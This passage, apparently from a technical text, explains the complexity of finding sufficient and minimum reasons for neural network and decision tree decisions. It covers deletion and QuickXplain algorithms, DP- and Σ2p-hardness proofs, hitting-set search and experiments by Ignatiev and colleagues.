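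This network is an easy case for a random order, which returns the large reason only when feature 1 comes first, with probability 1/n. A different network makes the small reason hard to find. Take 1,010 features, let s be the sum of the last 1,000, and use three hidden units:

h1 = relu(x1 + … + x10 − 9)

h2 = relu(s − 499)

h3 = relu(s − 500)

output 1 when h1 + h2 − h3 − 1 ≥ 0, otherwise 0.

The difference h2 − h3 is 1 when s is at least 500 and 0 when it is smaller, so the output is 1 when the first ten features are all 1 or at least 500 of the others are. For the all-ones input, the minimum reason is the first ten features, but any 500 of the others also form a subset-minimal reason. With a random order, the algorithm returns the first ten only if it reaches 501 of the others before any of the ten, which has a probability of about one in a thousand. Otherwise it returns 500 features,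 fifty times as many as necessary.

A decision tree can also have subset-minimal reasons of different sizes. *ExplAIner* (2026) uses two trees to prove that no formula in FOIL, a first-order logic for querying classifiers, defines minimum reasons. In the first tree, a decision has exactly two subset-minimal reasons, with 2^k features each. In the second, one reason has 2^k features and the other has more. A formula that defined minimum reasons would have to accept a certain reason in the first tree and reject its counterpart in the second.

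### Dropping features in groups

Checking features one at a time is wasteful if most of them are unnecessary. Junker's *QUICKXPLAIN* (2004) addresses a similar problem in constraint solving, where a user wants to know which few constraints make a problem unsolvable. It works with any constraint solver and uses divide and conquer to reduce the work. Wu and colleagues adapt it to neural networks and also give a simpler method based on binary search.

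The binary-search method splits the ordered list of features in half and checks whether it can drop the whole first half. If it can, it drops that half and checks the second half the same way, splitting it further if the check fails. If it cannot, it applies the same procedure to each half in turn. The splitting stops at single features, which the method keeps or drops as before.

Binary search returns the same reason as deleting features one at a time in the same order. If a group of features can be removed together, then by monotonicity one-at-a-time deletion would also have removed each of them. If the group cannot be removed, binary search splits it until it finds the features that must stay.

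The fewer features the method keeps, the more checks this saves. If it keeps none, two checks are enough. A group fails its check only if the method keeps at least one of its features, so if it keeps r features, at most r groups fail at each level of splitting. The number of checks therefore grows roughly as r log n.

If all the features stay, grouping costs more than it saves. Let k_m be the number of checks for m features in that case, with k_1 = 1 and k_2 = 2. Wu and colleagues derive

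k_2m = 2k_m + 1 and k_2m+1 = k_m+1 + k_m + 1

for larger sizes, since each split wastes one failed check. For 784 features this gives 1,295 checks instead of 784.

Their version of QuickXplain differs in that, when it can't drop the first half, it checks whether it can drop the whole second half before splitting either one. If so, it drops the second half and continues with the first. If it can't drop either half whole, it shrinks the first half while keeping the second fixed, then shrinks the second while keeping what remains of the first fixed. It needs ⌊log2 n⌋ + 1 checks when every feature is unnecessary and 2(n − 1) when every feature must stay, which is 1,566 for 784 features.

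Because QuickXplain can remove later features before earlier ones, it may return a different subset-minimal reason. The network for "x1 or (x2 and … and xn)" with 1,024 features shows how much this can matter:

| Position of feature 1 | One at a time | Binary search | QuickXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| last | 1,024 checks, returns {1} | 20 checks, returns {1} | 11 checks, returns {1} |
| first | 1,024 checks, returns the other 1,023 features | 1,535 checks, returns the other 1,023 features | 21 checks, returns {1} |

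When feature 1 comes first, QuickXplain cannot drop the half that contains it, so it drops the other half and repeats until only feature 1 remains. QuickXplain is not guaranteed to find a smaller reason in general. On image classifiers, though, Wu and colleagues found that its reasons were on average no larger than those from binary search and sometimes smaller, but it took longer.

Implementation details also affect the number of checks. Wu and colleagues point out that an earlier binary-search method, by Izza and colleagues (2024), returns to the start of the list each time it finds a feature that must stay. In the experiments with that method, it always made more checks than there were features.

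### How hard the problem is

A sufficiency check takes one call to an NP oracle, so a polynomial-time algorithm can find a subset-minimal reason with n oracle calls. Ignatiev and colleagues cite the corresponding result for Boolean formulas, that a linear number of calls to an NP solver is enough to find a prime implicant contained in a given satisfying assignment.

The deletion algorithm is also fast whenever its check is fast. For a formula that is an AND of clauses, a partial assignment is an implicant when its values make every clause true (apart from clauses that are always true). This is easy to check, so the algorithm finds a prime implicant in polynomial time. The check is also fast for decision trees, so the algorithm finds a subset-minimal reason for them in polynomial time, although their minimum-reason problem is NP-complete.

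For MLPs, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a subset-minimal reason unless P = NP. The empty set is a sufficient reason exactly when the network gives the same output on every allowed input, and it is then the only subset-minimal reason because every other set contains it. An algorithm that finds subset-minimal reasons therefore also decides whether a network is constant, which is coNP-hard by the earlier reduction from the tautology problem. This argument covers every algorithm, not only those that delete features, and applies even to networks with one hidden layer.

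In practice, even n calls can be too many when each one is a hard verification problem. Bassan and colleagues, who study networks built as sums of one-feature networks, note that the linear number of queries limits methods for finding subset-minimal reasons to relatively small models.

### Recognising a subset-minimal reason

Every decision has a subset-minimal reason, so the useful yes/no question is whether a given set S is one. For Boolean formulas, this means deciding whether a partial assignment is a prime implicant, which is complete for the class DP. A problem is in DP if its answer is yes exactly when the answers to an NP question and a coNP question are both yes.

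Deciding whether S is sufficient is in coNP. Deciding whether every feature of S is necessary is in NP, and the certificate is a list with one counterexample for each feature, showing that S is not sufficient without it. The deletion algorithm produces this list as it runs. When it keeps a feature i, it has found an allowed input that agrees with x on all the other features then in S but on which the network's output differs. Those features include all the others in the final reason, so the counterexample still works for that reason. Checking that a subset-minimal reason has no unnecessary feature then takes one run of the network per counterexample.

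To show that the question is DP-hard, we can start from the standard DP-complete problem: given two formulas F and G, is F satisfiable and G unsatisfiable? Add a new variable a and form

H = (a and not G) or (not a and not F).

Let x be the input with a = 1 and every other variable 0. If G is true at x, then G is satisfiable, and the reduction returns a fixed instance whose answer is no. Otherwise H is true at x, and the reduction returns the question of whether {a} is a subset-minimal reason.

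Setting a to 1 turns H into "not G", so {a} is sufficient exactly when G is unsatisfiable. Setting a to 0 turns H into "not F", which is false for some assignment exactly when F is satisfiable. If G is unsatisfiable, the empty set is therefore insufficient exactly when F is satisfiable. So {a} is a subset-minimal sufficient reason exactly when F is satisfiable and G is not.

Barceló and colleagues left subset-minimal reasons out of their 2020 paper for lack of space, but they did show how to translate Boolean circuits into MLPs. Applying this translation to H gives a network for which {a} is a subset-minimal reason exactly when {a} is a prime implicant of H. Recognising a subset-minimal reason for an MLP is therefore also DP-complete.

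### Why deletion fails for probabilistic guarantees

Monotonicity fails if S only has to preserve the output with probability at least δ when the free features take random values. In the three-feature network, the input (1,0,0) has output 1. If each free feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability and nothing is fixed, the output is 1 on five of the eight possible inputs, a probability of 0.625. Fixing feature 2 at 0 makes "x2 and x3" false, and the probability drops to 0.5.

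With δ = 0.6, the deletion algorithm fails to find a subset-minimal reason for this input. Taking the features in the order 1, 2, 3, it first checks {2,3}, gets a probability of 0.5 and keeps feature 1. It then drops features 2 and 3, because the output is always 1 when feature 1 is fixed. It returns {1}, although the empty set also meets the threshold.

In this example, a second pass through the features would remove feature 1. However, Bassan and colleagues show that repeated deletion can also fail to find a subset-minimal reason, even if it continues until no single feature can be removed. Removing either of two features alone may push the probability below δ, while removing both brings it back above δ.

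An efficient algorithm for the general problem is unlikely to exist. Bassan and colleagues cite a result by Arenas and colleagues (2022) that finding a subset-minimal probabilistic reason is NP-hard even for decision trees with independent, uniformly distributed features. Computing the probability for one set is easy there, so the hardness comes from the search. Bassan and colleagues prove a similar result for neural networks when the random values come from a fixed dataset. One can then compute each probability by running the network on the data points, but no polynomial-time algorithm finds a subset-minimal reason unless P = NP.

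## Why finding a minimum reason is harder

The deletion algorithm finds a subset-minimal reason with n sufficiency checks, but which one it finds depends on the order of the features, and a much smaller reason may exist without the algorithm detecting it. Barceló and colleagues proved that deciding whether an MLP's decision has a sufficient reason with at most k features is Σ2p-complete when every 0/1 vector is an allowed input. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no polynomial-time algorithm can therefore always find a minimum reason, even if each sufficiency check counts as a single step.

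### Membership in Σ2p

The problem is in Σ2p because, as explained earlier, a nondeterministic algorithm can guess the set and confirm it with one oracle call. A deterministic algorithm has to search for the set, and checking every set of ten pixels in a 784-pixel image would take about 2 × 10^22 calls.

The difficulty depends on k being allowed to grow. For k = 1, a no answer has a short certificate, one counterexample for each of the n single-feature sets, so the question is in coNP. (Any of these counterexamples also rules out the empty set.) The same holds for k = 2, with n(n − 1)/2 counterexamples, and for any other constant. But when k grows with n, the number of candidate sets becomes exponential, and so does the size of this certificate. A yes answer has no obvious short proof either, since confirming that a given set is sufficient is coNP-complete.

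### Shortest Implicant Core

The hardness half of the proof starts from a problem called Shortest Implicant Core. A literal is a variable or its negation, and a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of terms, each an AND of literals. An implicant is an AND of literals that, when true, makes the whole formula true, so every term is an implicant. Given a DNF formula φ, one of its terms T (the "core") and a number k, the problem is to decide whether φ has an implicant made up of at most k of the literals in T.

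Umans proved that this problem is Σ2p-complete in *The minimum equivalent DNF problem and shortest implicants* (2002). The paper is mainly about a problem close to Quine's, which is to decide whether a given DNF formula has an equivalent one of at most a given size. According to Buchfuhrer's *The complexity of formula minimization* (2008), minimisation problems of this kind inspired Meyer and Stockmeyer to define the polynomial hierarchy in the early 1970s. Umans was the first to prove the DNF version complete for the second level, in 1998.

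*Completeness in the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy* (Schaefer and Umans, 2002), a catalogue of more than 80 complete problems at the second level and above, allows the core to be any implicant of φ, while Barceló and colleagues require it to be a term of φ. The two versions are equally hard. Adding an implicant to φ as an extra term does not change which assignments make φ true, so any instance of the catalogue's version can be converted directly into an instance of the other.

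An implicant inside a core resembles a sufficient reason for an input x, because the implicant can use only literals from the core and the sufficient reason can fix features only at their values in x.

Take the formula

φ = (not c) or (a and b)

with the core "a and b" and k = 1. The literal "a" alone is not an implicant, because φ is false when a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1. By symmetry "b" alone is not one either, and the empty set fails on the same assignment. So the answer is no, and the shortest implicant inside this core has two literals.

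### Why the direct translation fails

An MLP can simulate any Boolean circuit, so one can compute φ. But pairing that network with an input that makes the core true and the same k doesn't give a correct reduction, because an input needs a value for every feature, while the core may leave some variables open. In the example, the core sets a = 1 and b = 1 but doesn't mention c.

Suppose the reduction fills in c = 0, which gives the input (a, b, c) = (1, 1, 0). Fixing c at 0 makes "not c" true, so {c} is a sufficient reason with one feature. The answer to the network question is then yes, although the answer to the original instance is no.

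Filling in c = 1 would repair this example, because {a, b} is then the only subset-minimal reason. But for some formulas every choice fails. Consider

ψ = (a1 and a2 and c) or (b1 and b2 and not c) or (a1 and a2 and b1 and b2)

with the last term as core and k = 3. No literal of the core can go. Without b2, for instance, ψ is false when b2 = 0 and c = 0, and without a1 it is false when a1 = 0 and c = 1. The answer is therefore no. With c = 1, however, {a1, a2, c} is a sufficient reason with three features, and with c = 0, so is {b1, b2, c}.

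Both failures happen because a reason can fix c by including a single feature. If fixing c required more than k features, no reason within the size limit could do so.

### Copying the outside variables

Barceló and colleagues replace each variable outside the core by k + 1 copies. They write out the formula once for each copy, leave the core variables shared, and join the results with AND. For the small example with k = 1, this gives

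φ′ = ((not c1) or (a and b)) and ((not c2) or (a and b)).

The input is now a = 1, b = 1, c1 = 0, c2 = 0. Fixing c1 makes the left half true, but the right half is still false when c2 = 1 and a = 0, so {c1} is no longer sufficient. The subset-minimal reasons are {a, b} and {c1, c2}, which have two features each, so the answer for k = 1 is correctly no.

The formula needs an AND between the two halves because, with an OR, fixing c1 at 0 would make the whole formula true and {c1} would again be sufficient.

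A small network computes φ′:

u = relu(a + b − 1)

v1 = relu(c1 − u)

v2 = relu(c2 − u)

output 1 when −v1 − v2 ≥ 0, otherwise 0.

On 0/1 inputs, u is 1 when a and b are both 1. The unit v1 is 1 exactly when the left half of φ′ is false, which requires c1 = 1 and u = 0, and v2 does the same for the right half. The output is 1 when neither half is false. (Two further units carry c1 and c2 past the first layer.)

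### The proof

Let φ be any DNF formula with core T. The variables in T are the core variables, and the others are the outside variables. If k is at least the number of literals in T, then T itself is a short enough implicant, and the reduction returns a fixed instance whose answer is yes. Otherwise, for each i from 1 to k + 1, let φi be the formula φ with every outside variable w replaced by its own copy wi, and let

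φ′ = φ1 and φ2 and … and φk+1.

Since k is smaller than the number of literals in T, there are at most that many copies, and φ′ has polynomial length. The simulation works for any circuit, so it yields an MLP for φ′ in polynomial time, even though φ′ is no longer a DNF formula and expanding it into one could take exponentially many terms. The input x gives the core variables the values that make T true and sets every copy of every outside variable to 0. T is a term of each φi, so the network outputs 1 on x.

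The reduction is correct if φ has an implicant of at most k literals inside T exactly when the decision on x has a sufficient reason of at most k features.

Suppose first that C is such an implicant, and let S be the set of its variables. Let z be any allowed input that agrees with x on S. For each i, the values in z of the core variables and the i-th copy of the outside variables form an assignment for φ that makes C true. Since C is an implicant, this assignment also makes φ true, so φi is true on z. Every φi is therefore true on z, so φ′ is true and the network outputs 1. Hence S is a sufficient reason, and it has at most k features.

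Conversely, suppose S is a sufficient reason for x with at most k features. No two of the k + 1 copies share a feature, so at least one copy, say copy j, has no feature in S. Let C consist of the literals of T whose variables are in S. C has at most k literals, and we still have to show that C is an implicant of φ.

Take any assignment σ of φ's variables that makes C true. Build an input z in which the core variables and the j-th copy of the outside variables have the values from σ, and all other copies have their values from x. Then z agrees with x on S:

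- The core variables in S have the values that make C true, both in σ and in x.
- S contains no feature of copy j.
- On the other copies, z is the same as x.

Since S is sufficient, the network outputs 1 on z, so every φi is true, including φj. But z gives the variables of φj the same values that σ gives the variables of φ, so φ is true under σ. This holds for every σ that makes C true, so C is an implicant of φ.

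The argument would still work if the copies had values other than 0 in x. The networks it produces need only two hidden layers, since the first can compute the terms and the second can detect, for each copy, whether all its terms are false.

Buchfuhrer uses a related device to control the size of formulas. He replaces a variable by an AND of w new variables, so that each occurrence of the old variable counts w times. The same idea gives an alternative to copying the whole formula. Build one ordinary network for φ, and in place of each outside variable c feed it the unit

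relu(c1 + … + ck+1 − k),

which is 1 only when all k + 1 copies are 1. Let all the copies be 1 in x. A set of k features leaves at least one copy free. Setting that copy to 0 makes c equal to 0, and leaving all the copies at 1 makes c equal to 1, so the k features cannot settle c either way. In this version the values in x do matter, because if the copies were 0, fixing just one of them would fix c at 0.

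### A direct reduction from "there is, for all"

Shortest Implicant Core is proved hard by a reduction from the most basic complete problem for Σ2p. That problem is to decide, given a DNF formula F over two groups of variables e1, …, em and y1, …, yr, whether some assignment of the e variables makes F true for all assignments of the y variables. Schaefer and Umans credit the completeness of this problem and its counterparts at higher levels to Stockmeyer and Wrathall. Umans's reduction to Shortest Implicant Core is long, but there is a short direct reduction for networks, in which the features of a reason serve as the "there is" quantifier and the free features as the "for all" quantifier.

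Give each variable ei two features, pi and qi, where pi stands for "ei is true" and qi for "ei is false". Let F* be F with each literal "ei" replaced by pi and each literal "not ei" replaced by qi. The network computes

G = (p1 or q1) and … and (pm or qm) and F*.

The input x sets every pi and qi to 1 and every y variable to 0, and the size limit is k = m. If G is false on x, then F is false whenever all the y variables are 0, whatever the values of the e variables, because changing a pi or qi from 1 to 0 can never make F* true. In that case, the reduction returns a fixed instance whose answer is no.

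Otherwise, a sufficient reason must contain pi or qi for every i, since a counterexample could set both to 0 if it contained neither. A reason with at most m features must therefore contain exactly one feature from each pair and no y variable. Any such set defines an assignment of the e variables, with ei = 1 if it contains pi and ei = 0 if it contains qi. The completions most likely to change the output set the free p and q features to 0, and on these F* has the same value as F under the chosen assignment. So the set is sufficient exactly when that assignment makes F true for all values of the y variables.

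With one variable of each kind, let F be "(e and y) or (not e and not y)", which is true when e equals y. No single value of e equals both values of y, so the answer is no. The network computes

G = (p or q) and ((p and y) or (q and not y)),

and the input is (p, q, y) = (1, 1, 0). None of the three single-feature sets is sufficient. {p} fails on (1, 0, 0), {q} fails on (0, 1, 1), and {y} fails on (0, 0, 0). Two features are enough, for example p and q together.

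This reduction is shorter than the one through Shortest Implicant Core, but it proves much less about the size of reasons. In the example, a no instance has a reason only one feature over the limit, so the reduction doesn't show that approximating the minimum is hard.

### What completeness rules out

Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm could always find a minimum reason by calling a verifier, perhaps n^10 times instead of n. Each sufficiency check is one call to an NP oracle, so the minimum-reason question would be solvable in polynomial time with an NP oracle. Every problem in Σ2p reduces to the minimum-reason question, so all of Σ2p would be solvable in this way. The complements of those problems would be too, because the algorithm can reverse its final answer. Questions of the form "there is, for all" would then be no harder than those of the form "for all, there is", and every higher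 level of the polynomial hierarchy would collapse into P with an NP oracle. Most theorists believe that this collapse does not happen. Buchfuhrer makes the same point for people who design logic circuits, whose minimisation programs often call a solver for the tautology problem.

A verifier also returns a counterexample when a check fails, but this doesn't weaken the conclusion. For 0/1 features, an algorithm can construct a counterexample with at most n further queries to an NP oracle. It checks whether a counterexample exists with the first free feature set to 0, fixes that feature to 0 if so and to 1 otherwise, and repeats this for each remaining free feature. The conclusion also covers algorithms that choose each set to check based on earlier answers.

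The table sets the minimum-reason question beside three others about an MLP's decision on an input x.

| Question | Complexity | Calls to an NP solver |
|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features alter the decision? | NP-complete | 1 |
| Is S a sufficient reason? | coNP-complete | 1 |
| Is S a subset-minimal reason? | DP-complete | 2 |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | Σ2p-complete | no polynomial number, unless the hierarchy collapses |

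Finding a smallest explanation for an MLP's decision is NP-hard, as is often said, but that description understates the difficulty. NP-hardness alone does not rule out solving the problem with one call to a good solver. Finding the smallest change that alters a decision is also NP-hard, yet it takes only about log n calls, one for each step of a binary search on the size k of the change. "NP-hard" describes decision trees more accurately, since their minimum-reason question is NP-complete. Bassan and colleagues give NP-hardness for trees and Σ2p-hardness for neural networks.

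### Shortest implicants without a core

The core condition makes a large difference for DNF formulas. Without it, an implicant may use any literals, and Schaefer and Umans list the shortest-implicant problem as complete for GC(log² n, coNP). This class contains the questions that an algorithm can settle by guessing O(log² n) bits and then making one coNP check. It lies between coNP and Σ2p, which allows guesses of polynomial length.

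A guess this short is enough because a shortest implicant must be nearly the same as one of the formula's terms. Let C be a shortest implicant of a DNF formula with m terms. When C's literals are true, the formula is true for every assignment of the remaining variables, so its terms must together cover all these assignments. A term with r undecided literals covers a fraction 1/2^r of them. If every term covered less than 1/m of the assignments, the m terms could not cover them all. Hence some term t has at most log2 m undecided literals, and all its other literals are in C.

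C is a shortest implicant and t is also an implicant, so C has no more literals than t. C lacks at most log2 m of t's literals, so it has at most log2 m literals that are not in t. One can therefore specify C by naming t, the literals to remove from it and the literals to add. With 1,000 terms, this means removing at most nine literals and adding at most nine. There are on the order of log n names and each takes about log n bits, where n is the size of the formula.

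The argument fails when the implicant must lie inside a core. The term t may then contain literals from outside the core, which makes it inadmissible as an implicant, and C may have to be far longer than t. Nothing then limits the number of literals an algorithm would have to guess.

According to Schaefer and Umans, the shortest-implicant problem for circuits remains Σ2p-complete without the core condition. It is also Σ2p-complete for Boolean formulas that need not be in DNF. Since MLPs can simulate circuits, it is likewise Σ2p-complete to decide whether an MLP's output can be forced to be 1 by fixing at most k features, when the values can be chosen freely rather than taken from a particular input.

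### Approximate minimum reasons

Finding a reason that is not much larger than the minimum is also hard in the worst case. A minimisation problem is Σ2p-hard to approximate within a factor r if it is Σ2p-hard to distinguish instances whose smallest solution has size at most k from instances whose smallest solution has size more than r × k. Umans proved this for Shortest Implicant Core with r = n^δ, for some constant δ > 0, where n is the size of the instance. His proof relies on dispersers, which are sparse graphs whose links are spread out almost as evenly as random ones would be. Dick and Umans (2009), in *Improved inapproximability factors for some Σp2 minimization problems*, note that better dispersers have since raised the exponent δ to 1 − ε, for any ε > 0. This is close to the limit, because the whole core is at most n times as large as the shortest implicant, provided that implicant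 has at least one literal.

The copying step carries this result over to networks if the number of copies is one more than the number of literals in T, whatever k is. The core variables form a sufficient reason, so a minimum reason has at most as many features as T has literals and therefore includes no features from at least one copy. By the argument in the proof, its core variables then give an implicant inside T that is no longer than the reason. Conversely, every implicant inside T gives a sufficient reason of the same size, so the minimum reason and the shortest implicant inside T have the same size. The copies increase the number of features from v variables in the formula to at most about v² in the network, so the factor is smaller when expressed in terms of the network's features. It is Σ2p-hard to approximate a minimum reason within a factor of N^(1/2 − ε), where N is the number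 of features.

Unless the hierarchy collapses, no polynomial-time rule for ordering the features can therefore make the deletion algorithm guarantee a reason within that factor of the minimum, even if the rule may call a verifier. Without a verifier, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any factor unless P = NP, because it would have to recognise constant networks.

### Earlier results in logic

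Logicians knew of problems where some solution is easy to find but a smallest one is hard to find before anyone studied explanations of neural networks. In *The Complexity of Logic-Based Abduction*, Eiter and Gottlob (1995) studied a general form of the problem that Ignatiev and colleagues later applied to classifiers. Given a logical theory, a set of hypotheses and an observation, an explanation is a set of hypotheses that is consistent with the theory and, together with it, entails the observation. Deciding whether any explanation exists is already Σ2p-complete in propositional logic, because the consistency condition can rule out every set that would entail the observation. A classifier's decision always has an explanation, since the full set of features is one, and the problem reaches the second level of the polynomial hierarchy only when the explanation's size is limited.

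A closer parallel is the removal of redundant clauses from a set of clauses, where each clause is an OR of literals. Liberatore's *Redundancy in Logic I* considers subsets that are equivalent to the whole set but stop being equivalent if any clause is removed. One can find such a subset by going through the clauses and deleting each one implied by those that remain, just as the deletion algorithm drops features. Deciding whether a given subset meets this definition is DP-complete, as is recognising a subset-minimal reason for an MLP. Deciding whether such a subset with at most k clauses exists is Σ2p-complete.

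This last problem reduces to the minimum-reason question using the same copying step. Each clause gets a selector feature whose value in x is 1. The network outputs 1 on an assignment of the clauses' variables if the assignment violates a selected clause or satisfies every clause. Fixing the selectors of some clauses at 1 then forces the output to be 1 exactly when every assignment that satisfies those clauses also satisfies all the others. The clauses' variables serve as the outside variables, and k + 1 copies of them, joined by AND, keep them from contributing to a small reason.

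Liberatore also gives a test for whether a set of clauses has only one such subset, and it works equally well for sufficient reasons. For each feature, the test checks whether all the other features together are sufficient. If they are not, the feature is necessary, meaning that it belongs to every sufficient reason. If the necessary features are sufficient by themselves, they form the only subset-minimal reason, which is therefore also the minimum, and the test has found it with n + 1 checks. Conversely, if a decision has only one subset-minimal reason, every feature in that reason is necessary, so the test always detects this case. In the three-feature network that computes "x1 or (x2 and x3)", flipping feature 1 or feature 3 of the input (0,1,0) changes the output, and flipping feature 2 does not. The set {1,3} is sufficient, so it is the minimum reason. For the input (1,1,1), no single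 flip changes the output, so no feature is necessary. The empty set is not sufficient, so the decision has more than one subset-minimal reason, and the test does not show which is smallest.

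## Searching for a minimum reason

The most direct way to find a minimum reason is to check sets of features in order of size, starting with the empty set, and stop at the first sufficient one. A 784-pixel image has about 307,000 sets of two pixels, 80 million of three and 2.4 trillion of five. Even at one millisecond per check, checking all the sets of three would take 22 hours, and all the sets of five 77 years.

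Monotonicity reduces this work slightly. If every set of five pixels fails, every smaller set fails too, so a sufficient set of six is minimum and only the sets of five need checking, but that still takes 2.4 trillion checks. Bassan and colleagues study networks built as sums of one-feature networks. They left exhaustive search out of their experiments because it would not finish in any reasonable time, even though their inputs were table rows with far fewer features than an image.

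### What a counterexample rules out

A failed check also produces a counterexample, which rules out many other sets. Let z be an allowed input that gets a different output from x, and let its difference set D be the features on which z and x differ. Every sufficient reason contains at least one feature of D, because if a set S contained none, z would agree with x on all of S and be a counterexample to it. A counterexample that changes only ten of the 784 pixels therefore rules out every set that avoids those ten, including 94% of all five-pixel sets.

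Conversely, a set that shares a feature with every difference set has no counterexample and is a sufficient reason. Such a set is called a hitting set of the difference sets. The sufficient reasons for a decision are therefore exactly the hitting sets of its difference sets, and the minimum reasons are the smallest hitting sets. There may be exponentially many difference sets, so listing them all first can take too long.

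### The hitting-set algorithm

Ignatiev and colleagues adapt a method from propositional abduction that collects difference sets only as it needs them:

1. Start with an empty collection of difference sets.
2. Find a smallest set h that hits every set in the collection.
3. Check whether h is a sufficient reason. If it is, return h.
4. If the check finds a counterexample, add its difference set to the collection and go back to step 2.

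Step 2 does not involve the network, but it is still NP-hard because Vertex Cover is the special case in which every set has two elements. Ignatiev and colleagues solve it with a maximum-satisfiability solver, which satisfies all of a formula's mandatory clauses and as many optional ones as it can. The mandatory clauses require the chosen features to hit every difference set, and each optional clause leaves out one feature.

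The first proposal to pass the check is a minimum reason. Let M be any minimum reason. Every sufficient reason hits every set in the collection, so M does too. Each proposal h is a smallest hitting set, so it has at most as many features as M. The size of every proposal, even one that fails the check, is therefore a lower bound on the size of a minimum reason. A proposal that passes is a sufficient reason, so it also has at least as many features as M, and the two sizes are equal.

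The algorithm always stops if the verifier gives a definite answer to every check. A counterexample to h agrees with x on h, so its difference set contains no feature of h. Once that set is in the collection, h no longer hits every set in it, and the algorithm never proposes h again. The number of feature sets is finite, even when the features take real values.

The table follows the algorithm on the three-feature network, which computes "x1 or (x2 and x3)", for the input (1,1,1).

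| Round | Proposal | Counterexample | New difference set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the empty set | (0,0,0) | {1,2,3} |
| 2 | {2} | (0,1,0) | {1,3} |
| 3 | {3} | (0,0,1) | {1,2} |
| 4 | {1} | none | |

In round 2, each of the three features hits {1,2,3}, so the solver could have proposed {1} then and finished. By round 4, feature 1 is the only one that hits all three sets by itself. The deletion algorithm returns {2,3} if it tries to drop feature 1 first. The hitting-set algorithm cannot return {2,3}, because it never proposes two features while a single feature hits every set collected so far.

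Small difference sets are more useful than large ones because fewer sets hit them. The first counterexample, (0,0,0), gave {1,2,3}, which any feature hits. One can often shrink such a set without calling the solver by resetting the changed features to their original values one at a time and keeping each reset that leaves the output different from f(x). Resetting feature 3 gives (0,0,1), where the output is still 0, so that reset is kept. Resetting feature 2 as well gives (0,1,1), and resetting feature 1 instead gives (1,0,1). The output is 1 in both cases, so features 1 and 2 stay changed. The difference set shrinks to {1,2} after three runs of the network.

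### How many rounds it takes

Each new difference set raises the size of the smallest hitting set by at most one, because adding any one feature from the new set to the old hitting set is enough to hit the new set. The algorithm therefore needs at least as many failed rounds as a minimum reason has features, and it can need exponentially more.

The earlier example network has 1,010 features and outputs 1 when the first ten are all 1 or at least 500 of the other 1,000 are. For the all-ones input, the minimum reason is the first ten. An input with output 0 has at least 501 zeros among the other 1,000 features, so every difference set misses at most 499 of them, which is fewer than half. The algorithm cannot propose ten features until its collection has no hitting set of nine, so for every choice of nine features from the other 1,000, the collection must contain a difference set that misses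 all nine. Each difference set misses all nine for fewer than one in 2^9 = 512 of these choices, so the algorithm needs more than 512 rounds, whichever counterexamples the verifier returns.

If the first group had 30 features instead of ten, the hitting-set algorithm would need more than 2^29 rounds, or over 500 million, by the same argument. The deletion algorithm would find the same reason with 1,030 checks if it tried the other 1,000 features first. The earlier proof that no algorithm can always succeed with a polynomial number of checks assumes that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse. This example does not depend on that assumption, but it applies only to the hitting-set algorithm.

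If the hitting-set algorithm stops early, it returns no sufficient reason, because all its proposals have failed. The size of its last proposal is still a lower bound on the size of the minimum reason. If that proposal had 40 features, for example, a 50-feature reason from the deletion algorithm is at most 25% larger than the minimum. Timeouts are a more serious problem for the hitting-set algorithm because an inconclusive check gives it neither a reason to return nor a new difference set to add, whereas the deletion algorithm can keep the feature and move on.

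### The first experiment on neural networks

Ignatiev and colleagues tested both algorithms on 12 public datasets with 9 to 32 features and 164 to 691 inputs each. For each dataset they trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 units, all at least 92% accurate. A run succeeded only if it explained every input in the dataset within 1,800 seconds in total, on a laptop. A mixed-integer programming solver generally ran the checks faster than the best general-purpose logic solver.

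With the mixed-integer solver, the search for minimum reasons succeeded on nine datasets. The table gives averages per input.

| Dataset | Features | Subset-minimal: size | Minimum: size | Subset-minimal: seconds | Minimum: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 9 | 5.15 | 4.86 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| glass | 9 | 7.82 | 7.68 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| glass2 | 9 | 5.20 | 4.51 | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| cleve | 13 | 8.62 | 7.89 | 0.32 | 5.14 |
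| cleveland | 13 | 9.23 | 8.92 | 0.34 | 2.03 |
| heart-statlog | 13 | 8.13 | 7.09 | 0.15 | 1.01 |
| voting | 16 | 4.56 | 3.46 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| hepatitis | 19 | 11.42 | 9.39 | 0.06 | 2.89 |
| spect | 22 | 7.31 | 6.44 | 0.07 | 0.67 |

The search ran out of time on the other three datasets, australian, auto and backache, which have 14, 25 and 32 features. It may still have found minimum reasons for some of their inputs, because the time limit applied to the whole dataset. For a dataset of 691 inputs, that limit allows an average of only 2.6 seconds per input. The number of features is a poor guide to the difficulty, since the search finished on spect with 22 features but not on australian with 14.

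They also trained networks with 15 or 20 hidden units to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 1 and 3, from images of 784 pixels. Subset-minimal reasons took about 53 seconds to find on average and contained 64% of the pixels, or about 500. The hitting-set algorithm found no minimum reason for any image within an hour. Since 784 checks took 53 seconds, an hour allows about 50,000 checks of the same difficulty. The search must have needed far more rounds than there are pixels, or its steps must have been much slower.

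Ignatiev and colleagues conclude that the overall advantage of minimum reasons "seems questionable". Their table supports this for small networks. Minimum reasons were between 2% and 24% smaller and took about 2 to 48 times as long to compute. On the glass data, they were smaller by about a seventh of a feature on average. The reduction was largest on the voting data, where each minimum reason took only a quarter of a second, so a user would have little reason not to compute one.

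The comparison does not show how large the gap gets on harder problems. It covers only datasets where the search finished, and these have at most 22 features, which limits how much larger than the minimum a subset-minimal reason can be. Averages also hide decisions where the deletion algorithm did badly. For the digit networks, nobody knew how far below 500 pixels the minimum was.

The voting data also allowed a comparison with an earlier Bayesian network classifier, whose shortest PI-explanations for one Republican congressman contained nine votes. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks on the same data and found subset-minimal reasons of three to five votes for the same congressman. They suggest that neural networks may generalise better than the Bayesian network classifier. This is weak evidence, because the reasons explain different classifiers. A short reason means that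 a few votes determine the network's decision, which could also be true of a network that ignores useful information.

### Exact reasons for short texts

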